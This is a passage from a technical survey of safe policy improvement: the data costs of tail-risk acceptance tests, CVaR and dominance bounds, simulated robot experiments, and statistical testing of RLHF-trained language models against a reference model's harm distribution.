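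Mixing is most useful for long episodes, where the toss happens at every decision and keeps the importance weights small. In an episode of ten independent decisions, the candidate that picks B 20% of the time and C otherwise has an average squared weight of about 206,000, so no realistic log can test it. A mixture that follows this candidate 20% of the time picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.48, 0.20 and 0.32, which reduces the average squared weight to 2.5. The mixture still dominates the behaviour policy and raises the mean return of the ten decisions by 7.2 points, from 556 to 563. Repeating the procedure with new data from the mixture allows further steps. As with the mean criterion, the user has to choose m from the training data.

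All of this requires the candidate's action probabilities, which the deep-learning methods above often can't provide. Moghimi and Ku, like Armengol Urpí and colleagues, favour deterministic actors because random actions add risk. When actions are continuous, a deterministic actor almost never picks exactly the action in the log, so nearly every importance weight is zero, and mixing doesn't fix this lack of overlap. A diffusion actor acts randomly but doesn't calculate the probabilities of its actions. A user can add a known amount of random noise to a deterministic actor and test the noisy version, which is then the version to deploy. Otherwise the test needs a learned model of the environment or new episodes collected by running the candidate.

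## What the stronger guarantee costs in data and in average return

A stricter criterion has three drawbacks. The test needs a longer log before it can accept any policy. At any given log length, it rejects more policies that do meet the criterion. The criterion also rules out some policies with a higher mean return, even if the user knows their return distributions exactly. Collecting more data helps with the first two problems but not the third.

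### Episodes needed without importance weights

Suppose first that the test episodes come from the candidate itself, so every weight is 1. Returns lie between 0 and 1, δ is 0.05, and the user wants a lower bound with a margin of 0.05, which is 4 points on the 0-to-80 scale of the three-action example.

For the mean, Hoeffding's inequality is enough. The average of n independent returns exceeds the true mean by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives

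n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) = 3.00/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600.

The one-sided DKW band has the same formula, so 600 episodes also give an upper curve that lies 0.05 above the estimated F at every return. That curve bounds the mean to within 0.05, and the median too if returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

For the 5% CVaR the same curve is useless. It allows for 5% of episodes being worse than the log shows, and those episodes could make up the entire worst 5%. An error of ε in F can move the CVaR by up to ε/α, as noted earlier, so a margin of 0.05 at α = 5% needs ε = 0.0025:

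n = 3.00/(2 × 0.0025²) ≈ 240,000.

This is 400 times the number for the mean, and the factor is 1/α².

Much of that factor comes from using the same margin at every return. A share near 5% is easier to estimate than one near 50%, because the standard deviations of the estimates from n episodes are 0.22/√n and 0.50/√n. The analyst can exploit this with the shortfall form of CVaR, in which x − S(x)/α is a lower bound on CVaR for any threshold x.

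The analyst picks x on the training data, close to the α-quantile, and puts an upper bound on S(x) with the test data. If x is no higher than the true quantile, at most a share α of the episodes contributes anything to S(x), and each contributes at most 1. The variance of the contributions is then at most α(1 − α). Dividing by α to get the CVaR divides the variance by α², which leaves v = (1 − α)/α, or 19 at the 5% level. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, needs the n that solves

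√(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3αn) = 0.05.

At α = 5% the answer is about 46,000. The required number now grows with 1/α instead of 1/α²:

| Level α | Episodes, band with one margin everywhere | Episodes, variance-based bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,400 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 15,000 | 9,800 |
| 10% | 60,000 | 22,000 |
| 5% | 240,000 | 46,000 |
| 1% | 6 million | 240,000 |

Both columns are worst cases. The error in F matters only between the lowest possible return and the α-quantile, so the band needs fewer episodes when the policy's α-quantile is low or the environment's lowest possible return is high. In the three-action example, the behaviour policy's 10% quantile is 40, halfway up the scale, so the band reaches a margin of 4 points on the policy's 10% CVaR with 15,000 episodes instead of 60,000.

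Tightening the failure probability δ requires much less additional data than tightening the level α. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the sample sizes in the table by about half, while lowering α from 5% to 1% multiplies them by 5 or 25, depending on the bound.

### What importance weights add

In safe policy improvement, the test episodes come from the old policy. For example, an episode might have ten decisions with two actions each. If the old policy picks the first action with probability 0.4 and the candidate picks it with probability 0.6, each occurrence of that action multiplies the episode's importance weight by 1.5. An episode that contains it ten times has a weight of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

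The number of extra episodes needed depends on what the bound uses. A bound based only on the largest weight must allow for contributions up to 58 times as large as before. The number of episodes grows with the square of that range, so it rises by a factor of about 3,300. A variance-based bound needs fewer episodes. The average weight is 1 and no weight exceeds 58, so the average squared weight is at most 58. In this case it is only 4.7, because few episodes contain the favoured action every time.

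| What the bound uses | Episodes for the mean | Episodes for the 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own episodes, no weights | 600 | 46,000 |
| Average squared weight of 4.7 | 13,000 | 270,000 |
| Variance, but only the limit of 58 on the weights | 140,000 | 2.8 million |
| Largest weight only | 2 million | 800 million |

The row for 4.7 assumes that the weights are unrelated to the returns. The cost is higher when the largest weights fall on the worst episodes, for example if the candidate often chooses a drug that the old policy rarely gave and that drug causes the bad outcomes.

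Huang and colleagues prove a lower limit for such hard cases. In their result, the worst-case average error of any CVaR estimate is at least a constant times

(D/α) √(E[w²]/n),

where D is the largest possible return. The number of episodes then grows with 1/α² again, and no estimator can avoid it. The theorem as printed also covers a log in which every weight is 1, and there it can't hold at every level with the same constant, since the variance-based calculation gives a smaller error when α is low. It is safest to read it as a statement about logs where the weights and the bad outcomes go together.

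They also give a practical band for the easier cases. At each of M chosen returns, the band's margin depends on the sample variance of the estimated F at that return, and checking M returns instead of one adds only a log M term. At low returns F is small, so its variance is usually small too, and the band is narrow where a CVaR bound needs it to be.

### What the bounds did in experiments

These calculations are for the worst case, so measurements are a useful comparison. Chandak and colleagues computed bounds on the mean, variance, median and CVaR of a candidate policy's return in three simulated settings: the diabetes task, a recommender system, and a grid world where the policy sees only part of the state and the data came from two old policies. They set δ to 0.05 and ran 30 trials.

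The CVaR was harder to bound than the median, as the theory predicts. The experiments don't show whether the penalty is closer to 1/α or to 1/α², because they didn't repeat the CVaR bound at several values of α.

The band could compete with a specialised bound on the mean partly because of how the comparison handled δ. The specialised bounds and the bootstrap each cover one quantity, so Chandak and colleagues ran each at δ/4 to make four of them hold together. This raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 4.4, which requires roughly 46% more data. Someone who wanted only the mean could run the specialised bound at the full δ. The paper's suggestion that the band can be worthwhile even for a single quantity is therefore less secure for the mean than for the variance.

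The band needs much less data to bound the variance because it uses each weight only once. The specialised variance bound estimates the average of w × G² and subtracts the square of the average of w × G. That squared term contains the weights twice, so a weight of 58 becomes about 3,300.

The upper and lower bounds also tightened at different speeds, because F can't go below 0 or above 1. The candidates were close to optimal, so most of their returns were high and F was close to 0 over much of the scale. The limit at 0 made the lower curve accurate there from the start, which tightened the upper bound on the mean. An acceptance test needs the lower bound on the candidate, which comes from the upper curve, and no similar limit tightens that curve at low returns.

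### Good policies that the test refuses

The shortage of evidence also affects candidates that should pass. In the three-action example, the best candidate that meets the stricter criteria picks B 20% of the time and C otherwise. Its mean return is 3.6 points above the old policy's.

The fairest comparison uses the best method for each test, which here is the direct estimate of the difference between the two policies with a constant subtracted from the return. The average weight under the old policy is 1, so replacing (w − 1) × G with (w − 1) × (G − c) leaves the average unchanged for any constant c. Setting c to the old policy's mean of 55.6 reduces the standard deviation of the contributions from 87 to 22. The same change works for F, with the old policy's F(x) as the constant.

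| Criterion | Test episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Mean no lower | 220 |
| First-order dominance, with up to 1 percentage point more zeros allowed | 1,000 |
| 10% CVaR, with a fall of up to 2 points allowed | 1,800 |

The first two figures are the sample sizes at which 80% of logs lead to acceptance, using the normal approximation for returns of 40 or more. The requirement for the zeros comes from the upper limit of about 9/n explained earlier. The CVaR test needs the most data because a 2-point fall in CVaR corresponds to only half a percentage point more zeros.

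With 500 test episodes, the test of means accepts this candidate for about 98% of logs. Both tail tests reject it every time, although it meets both criteria. Until the log is long enough, the user keeps the old policy and loses 3.6 points per episode. The CVaR test needs 1,600 more episodes than the test of means, so the extra loss is about 5,700 points.

This loss falls on the people the policy serves, so the user should weigh it before choosing a criterion. If the old policy is poor and decisions are frequent, a long wait may harm them more than the tail risk the test guards against.

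### Good policies that the criterion excludes

The stricter criteria limit the gain in the example to 3.6 points per episode, compared with 16.4 for "always B" under the mean criterion. A longer log does not reduce this 12.8-point difference.

In exchange, the share of episodes that return zero stays at 2% instead of rising to 10%. The user therefore gives up 12.8/0.08 = 160 points of return for each zero avoided, twice the largest return an episode can have. The trade benefits the user only if they consider a zero worse than a return of −160.

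Average return falls this much in the example because B, the only action with a high mean, is also the only one with a bad tail. If C returned 80 more often, the loss would be much smaller. In a real task, the loss depends on whether some behaviour is both safe and rewarding, and two studies from 2026 looked for such behaviour in simulated robots.

### Evidence from simulated robots

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the safety cost of policies in their worst episodes. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and its cost counts violations, such as entering a hazard or exceeding a speed limit. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if its ten highest costs averaged no more than the budget of 25 per episode.

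Five standard algorithms that limit the average cost all failed this check on three navigation tasks, where a robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. Their average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On the easiest task, three of the algorithms earned returns of about 25 but had mean costs of 47 to 52, which also exceeded the budget. Only CPO kept its mean cost within budget, at 19, but its average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 139 and its return was only 2.9.

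Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs. One blocked or penalised states from which a violation looked unavoidable, one gave the policy its remaining budget as an input, and two used the CVaR of the cost in training. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost on the easiest task stayed above about 130. None of the 16 constrained policies they evaluated in full on that task was tail-safe.

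The result was the opposite on tasks where robots had to run or walk below a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, penalises the predicted CVaR of the cost and explores actions that look promising. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the average cost, on both types of task.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: worst-tenth cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: worst-tenth cost |
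|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| Navigation, goals | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| Navigation, buttons | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |

The ordinary method had by far the worst tails on the runner and the hopper. OQ-SAC removed almost all of the tail cost there, but earned 12% less return on the runner and 25% less on the hopper. That loss may be avoidable. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty with one on the average predicted cost, the hopper earned 1,246 with a worst-tenth cost of 0.5. The differences are uncertain, since most figures come from three training runs and the runner's SAC-Lagrangian return had a standard deviation of 2,757.

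They attribute the contrast to the number of episodes that are both safe and rewarding. With OQ-SAC, all the runner's episodes stayed within budget and had a median return of 2,931. On the button task, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the total. Safe episodes on the goal task in the table earned almost nothing.

A high share of safe episodes doesn't guarantee a low cost in the worst ones, though. In a side experiment with a single training run per setting, a navigation policy with two hazards kept 94% of its episodes within budget but had a worst-tenth cost of 116 and earned nothing. Tetteh and Fleming point out that tail control worked only on speed-limit tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of how costs arise.

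Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) found almost the reverse pattern in *BCPPO*. Their method trains five networks to predict future cost, each on a different random part of the data, and penalises actions on which the predictions disagree. They compared it with six other methods on five tasks, training each method five times per task, for a total of 175 runs of a million steps each. The table compares it with CPO. Costs are per step, and the worst cost is the highest among 20 evaluation episodes, averaged over the five runs.

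| Task | BCPPO: return | BCPPO: worst cost | CPO: return | CPO: worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, goals | 17.4 | 0.173 | 25.1 | 1.695 |
| Navigation, buttons | 15.3 | 0.254 | 20.4 | 1.455 |
| Navigation, pushing | 0.72 | 0.198 | 0.31 | 1.464 |
| Hopper | 773 | 0.013 | 2,341 | 0.015 |
| Ant | 1,287 | 0.159 | 4,574 | 0.749 |

On the goal task, BCPPO cut the worst cost by 90%, but its return was 31% lower. On the pushing task, it had both a lower worst cost and a higher return. On the hopper, its return was a third of CPO's with nearly the same worst cost, and on the ant its return was 28% of CPO's.

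The two studies used tasks from the same families, so their disagreement most likely comes from the cost functions. Hou and colleagues replaced the tasks' own costs with an artificial one, a small penalty for large actions plus a spike when the robot's observations exceed a fixed size. Avoiding that spike may be easy for a navigating robot and hard for a running one, whereas under the original costs, avoiding hazards may be hard for the navigating robot and obeying a speed limit easy for the running one. A user therefore can't infer from the type of robot how much they would give up by using a tail criterion.

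Hou and colleagues also found that 18 of the 175 final policies met the budget on average while their worst cost exceeded it. The disagreement penalty is unlikely to explain the good results, because it acts only when the mean-cost penalty is on, which happened in 0.1% of logged updates on the ant task. Hou and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety.

In both studies, the policies learned by interacting with a simulator under a fixed cost budget, and nobody compared the result with an old policy or ran an acceptance test, as safe policy improvement would require. The results therefore help show which policies a criterion excludes, but not how long a test takes or how many good policies it rejects. A learner with only logged data would probably do worse, since it can't try the unusual behaviour that might be both safe and rewarding. The tail estimates are also rough, because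 the studies used 100 and 20 episodes, and bounding a 10% CVaR with a margin of 5% of the range can take 22,000.

### Ways to lower the cost

The simplest way to need less data is to accept a weaker guarantee. The figures below start from the variance-based bound at the 5% level, which needs 46,000 episodes run with the candidate policy.

| Change | Episodes needed | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
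| δ from 5% to 10% | 36,000 | Up to twice as many wrong acceptances |
| Margin from 0.05 to 0.10 | 12,000 | A bound twice as far below the estimate |
| α from 5% to 20% | 9,800 | Sensitivity to rare bad outcomes |

Raising α saves the most data but is the most dangerous, since in the three-action example the test accepts "always B" at any α of 18% or more. Enlarging the margin works only if the candidate is clearly better than the old policy or the user accepts a larger tolerance.

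Concentrating the band on the relevant part of the return scale also saves data. When only one quantity matters, Chandak and colleagues suggest choosing the key points that give the highest lower bound on it, and for CVaR those are at the low end. In the earlier test with 1,000 episodes and the concentration inequality, dividing δ among three key points gave a lower bound of 8.6 on the 10% CVaR. Giving all of δ to the point just below 40 raises the bound to 13.4 with the same data. The band then provides almost no information about the mean, so a user who also wants a bound on the mean has to reserve part of δ for it.

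Approximate bounds need even less data. With the normal approximation, the same 1,000 episodes give a bound of 29.1 instead of 13.4, and the true value is 32. But an approximation is least reliable when the log contains few bad outcomes, which is also when the user most needs the guarantee. A reasonable compromise is to use an approximate bound on the training data to decide whether a candidate is worth testing, and a strict bound to decide whether to accept it.

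Mixing the candidate with the old policy also reduces the logged data needed, but each round then improves the policy less. If mixing lowered the ratio in the ten-decision example from 1.5 to 1.2, the largest weight would be about 6 instead of 58.

Running the candidate for a limited number of new episodes removes the need for weights. In the ten-decision example, this cuts the number of episodes needed for the 5% CVaR from 270,000 to 46,000. But the people in those episodes bear the risk that the test is meant to rule out, so this option suits settings where a simulator, a supervisor or a backup system can step in.

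Of these changes, only a tolerance that lets the tail get worse recovers the return that a strict criterion excludes. Replacing the tail criterion with a tighter limit on the average is simpler to train but doesn't recover that return either. When costs can't be negative, the worst tenth of episodes can cost at most ten times the average, so a limit of 2.5 on the average cost guarantees a worst-tenth cost of at most 25. Tetteh and Fleming found that even looser limits could be enough. With a limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on both the runner and the hopper, with returns of 1,693 and 1,000, though each figure comes from a single training run. The limit of 2.5 would also exclude a policy that costs exactly 20 in every episode, even though its tail is well within budget.

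Better information about patients can recover some of the average return lost to the guarantee. Suppose a blood test identifies half of the 10% of patients who get a zero from B. A policy that gives B only to patients without a warning can then use it for 38% of all patients, instead of 20%, while keeping zeros to at most 2%. The best mean that meets the 10% CVaR criterion rises from 59.2 to 63.5. If the test identified every patient who would get a zero from B, the policy could give those patients C and the other 90% B, for a mean of 77.6 with no zeros, which is better than "always B". Both policies require a log that includes the test result for every patient, and the old policy must have used B often enough among patients without a warning.

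## Testing language models against a reference model's distribution of harm

With language models, the old policy is a reference model, usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The candidate is the same model after further training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An episode is one prompt and one response. Developers can send the same prompts to both models in private and score every response, so they can observe both return distributions directly and don't need importance weights.

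The score is a cost from a second model, which developers train on pairs of responses that people have compared for harmfulness. If the costs of two responses to the same prompt differ by d, the cost model predicts that people will judge the one with the higher cost more harmful with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 88% for a difference of 2. Higher costs are worse, so the bad tail is now the upper one, and a candidate first-order dominates the reference if its cost is no higher at any quantile.

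This training determines only the differences in cost between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost changes no prediction, so a cost of 0 separates safe from harmful responses only if something else sets the boundary there. Safe RLHF, which most of this work extends, adds a training term that pushes the costs of harmful responses above 0 and those of harmless ones below it. Comparing the candidate with a reference model also helps, because a cost shift that is the same for all prompts cancels out.

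Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below 0. Ideally every possible response would have a cost below 0, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes that problem as hard to solve with neural networks, so many methods constrain only the average.

### Testing the average on held-out prompts

High-confidence RLHF, the method of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds the acceptance test of the Seldonian framework to Safe RLHF. It splits the prompts into two parts and uses the first to train a candidate that is as helpful as possible subject to

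average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m.

Here τ is the cost limit, B the number of responses in a training batch, m the number of test prompts, and t about 1.28 for a failure probability of 10%. On the second part, the method computes a t-test upper bound on the average cost and returns the candidate only if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". (The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0, which is correct only for τ = 0.)

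Training is much stricter than the test. With 4,000 test prompts, the average has to be 0.02 standard deviations below the limit to pass. With batches of 128 responses, K is about 0.5, so the target margin in training is about 25 times as large. The extra margin makes up for comparing many versions of the model on the same prompts during training.

The returned model's average cost exceeds τ with probability at most δ, provided the t-test's normal approximation holds. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need the approximation, but it requires known limits on the cost. With 4,000 prompts, the t-test's margin is 2% of the cost's standard deviation, while Hoeffding's is 1.7% of the range of possible costs. Hoeffding's margin is usually much wider because the range is usually many times the standard deviation.

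Strictly, this is not safe policy improvement, because τ is a fixed number, not the reference model's average cost. If the reference model's average cost exceeds τ, a developer who goes back to that model after a failed test will be using one that violates the limit. The proof avoids this case by defining "No Solution Found" as safe.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method never returned an unsafe model. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials show that training was cautious enough, not whether the test would catch an unsafe candidate.

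A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and one trial at each of five cost limits:

| Cost limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met the limit | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| High-confidence RLHF met the limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

GPT-4o-mini judged the responses of high-confidence RLHF less harmful than those of Safe RLHF on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

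### Pulling the candidate back toward a safe model

High-confidence RLHF discards a candidate that fails. The method of *Conformal Policy Control* instead moves the candidate toward a safe policy until it meets the user's limit α on the average loss. It cuts each action's probability to at most β times the safe policy's and rescales the result:

π_β(a) ∝ min(π(a), β × π_safe(a)).

In the three-action example, suppose the old policy is the safe one and the candidate picks B 90% of the time and A and C 5% of the time each. Let the loss be 1 when the return is 0, and 0 otherwise.

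| β | A | B | C | Episodes that return 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 4.5 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 9% |

With a limit of 5% and perfect knowledge, the user would choose β = 0.5. The method has only the safe policy's data, so it starts from the smallest β and raises it as long as

(Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × largest possible loss)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α,

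where w is the importance weight of π_β relative to the safe policy. The w_max term treats the next episode as if it had the worst possible loss and the largest weight. With 100 logged episodes, two of them zeros, the method stops at β ≈ 0.26 and B gets a share of 34% instead of 50%.

This method still needs importance weights because it has losses only for the safe policy's actions. It is useful when scoring an action requires a laboratory experiment, but a developer with a cost model can sample the candidate policy directly. To use the clipped policy, the system draws actions from the safe policy and accepts each with probability min(1, π/(β × π_safe)). At β = 0.5 it needs 2.5 draws on average.

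The theorem bounds the average loss by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is now the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one data point changes. With α = 5% and B = 1, an ε of 0.02 raises the bound to 6.9%. In the example, one more zero among the 100 episodes would cut β from 0.26 to 0.13, so β is not very stable with so little data. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

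The guarantee holds on average over data sets, not for 95% of them. It also covers only the average loss. If the loss is 1 when a response's cost exceeds x and 0 otherwise, the method controls the share of responses whose cost exceeds x, but not the rest of the distribution.

None of the three experiments involved harmful responses. One filtered false claims out of medical answers and did not change a policy. Another selected training data for regression models and kept violations at the 20% limit. In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters wrote sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates protein design. Without a limit on violations, more than 80% of its sequences eventually violated the constraints. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

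### Training toward dominance

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD, brings the whole cost distribution into training. Chittepu and colleagues maximise helpfulness subject to

average over all levels q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q_new are the cost quantiles of the two models. This is the area between the quantile curves where the new model is better. The tolerance described earlier limits the area where it is worse, which this constraint leaves out.

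To train on this quantity, they treat it as an optimal transport problem. Given N costs from each model, optimal transport pairs each of the new model's costs with one of the reference's so that the total charge is as low as possible. The charge for a pair is zero unless the reference's cost is higher. Pairing the costs in sorted order is optimal, so the average charge equals the area described above.

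The gradient of sorted matching can jump, because a tiny change in one cost can swap two matches. Chittepu and colleagues therefore add a small entropy term that smooths the matching, and solve the smoothed problem with Sinkhorn iterations. These are differentiable steps that alternately rescale the rows and columns of a matrix until every cost has its full share of matches.

The gradient gives each response a bonus for every quantile of the new model's cost that the response's own cost doesn't exceed. Apart from the blurring, the bonus is positive only at quantile levels where the new model is already better than the reference. Training therefore doesn't directly reward lowering a quantile that has become worse, but it does reward replacing a harmful response with one whose cost is low enough to fall in the improved range. Once the area exceeds κ, the weight on the whole term starts to fall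 and can reach zero.

A user who cares most about the tail can weight the levels with a function w(q). If w never decreases as q rises, the result is one of the spectral risk measures described earlier. Equal weights give the mean, w = 2q gives a linear measure, and a weight of 10 on the top tenth and 0 elsewhere gives the 10% CVaR.

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with κ = 10. The reference had an average cost of about 0, so they set Safe RLHF's limit to −10 for comparison. They measured safe responses on BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful prompts and labelled answers, using the same cost model as in training. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare answers in pairs on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts that they didn't use in training.

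| Model | Safe responses, BeaverTails | HarmBench against reference: won / lost | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 68% / 12% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 67% / 25% | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, 10% CVaR | 97% | 73% / 11% | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 75% / 13% | 28% / 20% |

RAD's gains came from giving the tail more weight. With equal weights (ordinary first-order dominance), RAD did no better than Safe RLHF and lost to the reference on twice as many HarmBench prompts. The CVaR version was safer but less helpful than Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model, while the exponential version was about as helpful. All figures are averages over three training runs.

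### A model that passes while its worst responses get worse

Chittepu and colleagues remark that a large value of their measure "does not by itself certify" dominance by the new model. Four quantiles are enough to show why. Rank each model's responses from least to most harmful and divide them into four equal groups:

| Group | Reference cost | New model's cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least harmful quarter | −15 | −45 | 30 better |
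| Second quarter | −5 | −25 | 20 better |
| Third quarter | 5 | −5 | 10 better |
| Most harmful quarter | 15 | 35 | 20 worse |

The improvements average (30 + 20 + 10 + 0)/4 = 15, so the new model passes with κ = 10. If costs above 0 count as harmful, the share of safe responses also rises, from 50% to 75%. But the most harmful quarter is 20 points worse, and because this decline counts as 0 in the average, the model would still pass if that quarter's cost were 1,000.

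In that case, a limit on the average would have caught the problem. Improvements minus deteriorations equal the fall in average cost, so any model whose average cost is at least 10 below the reference's must have improvements of at least 10. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is therefore weaker than the average-cost constraint it replaces.

The same subtraction works for the other weightings:

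| Weighting | Improvements | Deteriorations | Fall in the risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean) | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Linear | 8.75 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 10% CVaR | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Only the improvements count toward κ. CVaR weights reject this model, but the same problem can occur within the tail. Suppose the reference's worst tenth is split equally between harm values of 20 and 60, and the new model's between −20 and 160. The improvements average 20 over the tail, so the model passes, although its 10% CVaR has risen from 40 to 70.

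Chittepu and colleagues state that a lower risk measure follows only if the deteriorations are smaller than κ. They expect the deteriorations to approach zero near the end of training, but they report improvements minus deteriorations, so a reader can't check this.

A constraint that excludes the example is the earlier limit on the bad area, written for costs:

average over all levels q of max(0, Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q)) ≤ tolerance.

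The example has a value of 5, so it fails at any smaller tolerance, and a tolerance of 0 requires full dominance. Because the value is an average, a tolerance of 0.5 would still let one response in 1,000 become 500 points worse. Requiring Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) + tolerance at every quantile level q prevents that.

Even full dominance allows the new model to be more harmful than the reference on some prompts if it is safer on others. If the reference helps with poisons but not bombs, and the new model does the reverse, their cost distributions can be identical. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) compares the models prompt by prompt. It measures how far the log-probability of the desired safe answer falls on each safety example, and limits the share of examples where the fall exceeds a threshold.

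The share of examples whose degradation exceeds a threshold has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with the average of a ramp function, which is never lower than the share. With a threshold of 0.1 and a maximum share of 5%, the constraint simplifies to keeping the average of max(0, degradation) at or below 0.005. One example in 200 with a degradation of 1, which makes the safe answer 2.7 times less likely, is enough to reach this limit.

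### Certifying dominance on held-out samples

Even with the corrected constraint, RAD would still only be a training method, so certifying its final model would require the held-out test. RAD estimates quantiles from the current batch, adjusts the penalty during training, and returns whatever model it ends with. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the CVaR of the reward and has the same limitation.

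Many of the statistical tools for this test already exist. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) turns held-out losses into upper bounds on quantiles, CVaR and spectral risk measures, and *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such bounds to choose prompts for a language model. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) argues that bounds built from a confidence band are often too conservative. All three papers bound the risk of a single model, so a comparison also needs a bound on the reference model's risk.

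*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* compares models by testing for almost dominance. Its null hypothesis is that the violation ratio, the squared deteriorations divided by all squared differences, is above a threshold. To rank several models, it drops the threshold and compares their ratios, which for two models amounts to a threshold of 0.5. In the four-quantile example, the ratio is 400/1,800, or about 0.22, for first-order dominance and about 0.35 for second-order dominance. Both are below 0.5, so given enough samples, the ranking would put the new model first under both orders.

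An acceptance test for strict first-order dominance can use the paired differences described earlier. Developers give both models the same held-out prompts. For each cost x, they count the prompts on which only the reference's response has a cost above x and compare that with the number on which only the new model's response does. The test at each x can again use the full δ.

With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the test can pass even at harm scores that the reference exceeds in only one response in 1,000. If the reference exceeds a score x on four prompts and the new model on none, the test passes at x, because a new model that was no better there would be favoured on all four with probability at most 1/16, which is below δ. At scores that the reference exceeds more rarely, a strict test will usually fail, as it will at the harmless end of the scale. Developers therefore have to fix a range of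 scores or a tolerance before the test. They can also extend the range by adding prompts, which takes only computing time if they have more of the same kind.

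## How an accepted policy can still turn out worse

An acceptance test with δ = 5% accepts a worse policy for at most 5% of logs. That limit accounts only for chance variation between logs. If the worst possible return is lower than the analyst assumed, the action probabilities are wrong, or the environment changes after the log ends, the error rate can be far higher, and a longer log often doesn't lower it.

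### Disasters missing from the log

An event that doesn't occur in n independent episodes can still have a probability of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 episodes run with the candidate itself, an unseen disaster could still have a rate of 0.3%. A log from the old policy is weaker evidence, because the old policy picked C in only about 200 of 1,000 logged episodes. The bound for "always C" is therefore 1.5%.

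Suppose C also returns −1,000 in 0.3% of episodes. Its 10% CVaR is then (0.003 × (−1,000) + 0.097 × 40)/0.1 = 8.8 instead of 40. The old policy's CVaR falls only from 32 to 25.8, because it picks C in one episode out of five, so "always C" no longer meets the criterion. But about 30% of logs with 2,000 episodes would contain no −1,000 return, and in those logs C looks as safe as before.

Whether the test accepts "always C" on such a log depends on G_min, the lowest possible return, which the analyst has to supply. If the analyst sets G_min to 0, the lowest logged return, the CVaR test can accept with 2,000 episodes. With the correct value of −1,000, the test can't accept until the upper bound on C's disaster rate is below about 0.1%. That requires about 16,000 logged episodes without a disaster, even if the analyst knows everything else exactly.

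Chandak and colleagues suggest computing G_min, the lower limit on returns, from the worst single reward, as R_min/(1 − γ). If the worst reward is −2 and γ is 0.99, this gives −200. No return can fall below this limit, but it is often far below any return a policy would get, which lowers the CVaR bound. Raising every return below a chosen floor to that floor also guarantees a lower limit, but the test then ignores differences below the floor, as restricted dominance does.

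A disaster that occurs in 0.3% of episodes has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in the first 1,000 episodes after deployment. A supervised launch will therefore usually reveal it, but about three disasters can be expected in that time. If even one is too many, the user has to specify the outcome in advance and block the actions that can lead to it, as the shield of Galesloot and colleagues does.

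### Actions the old policy never took

Importance weighting needs the overlap described earlier, which *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls full support. Suppose the old policy never took action D, which returns 80 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and the candidate picks C and D half the time each. Only the C episodes contribute to the candidate's estimated F:

| Return x | Candidate's estimated F | Candidate's true F | Old policy's F |
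|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
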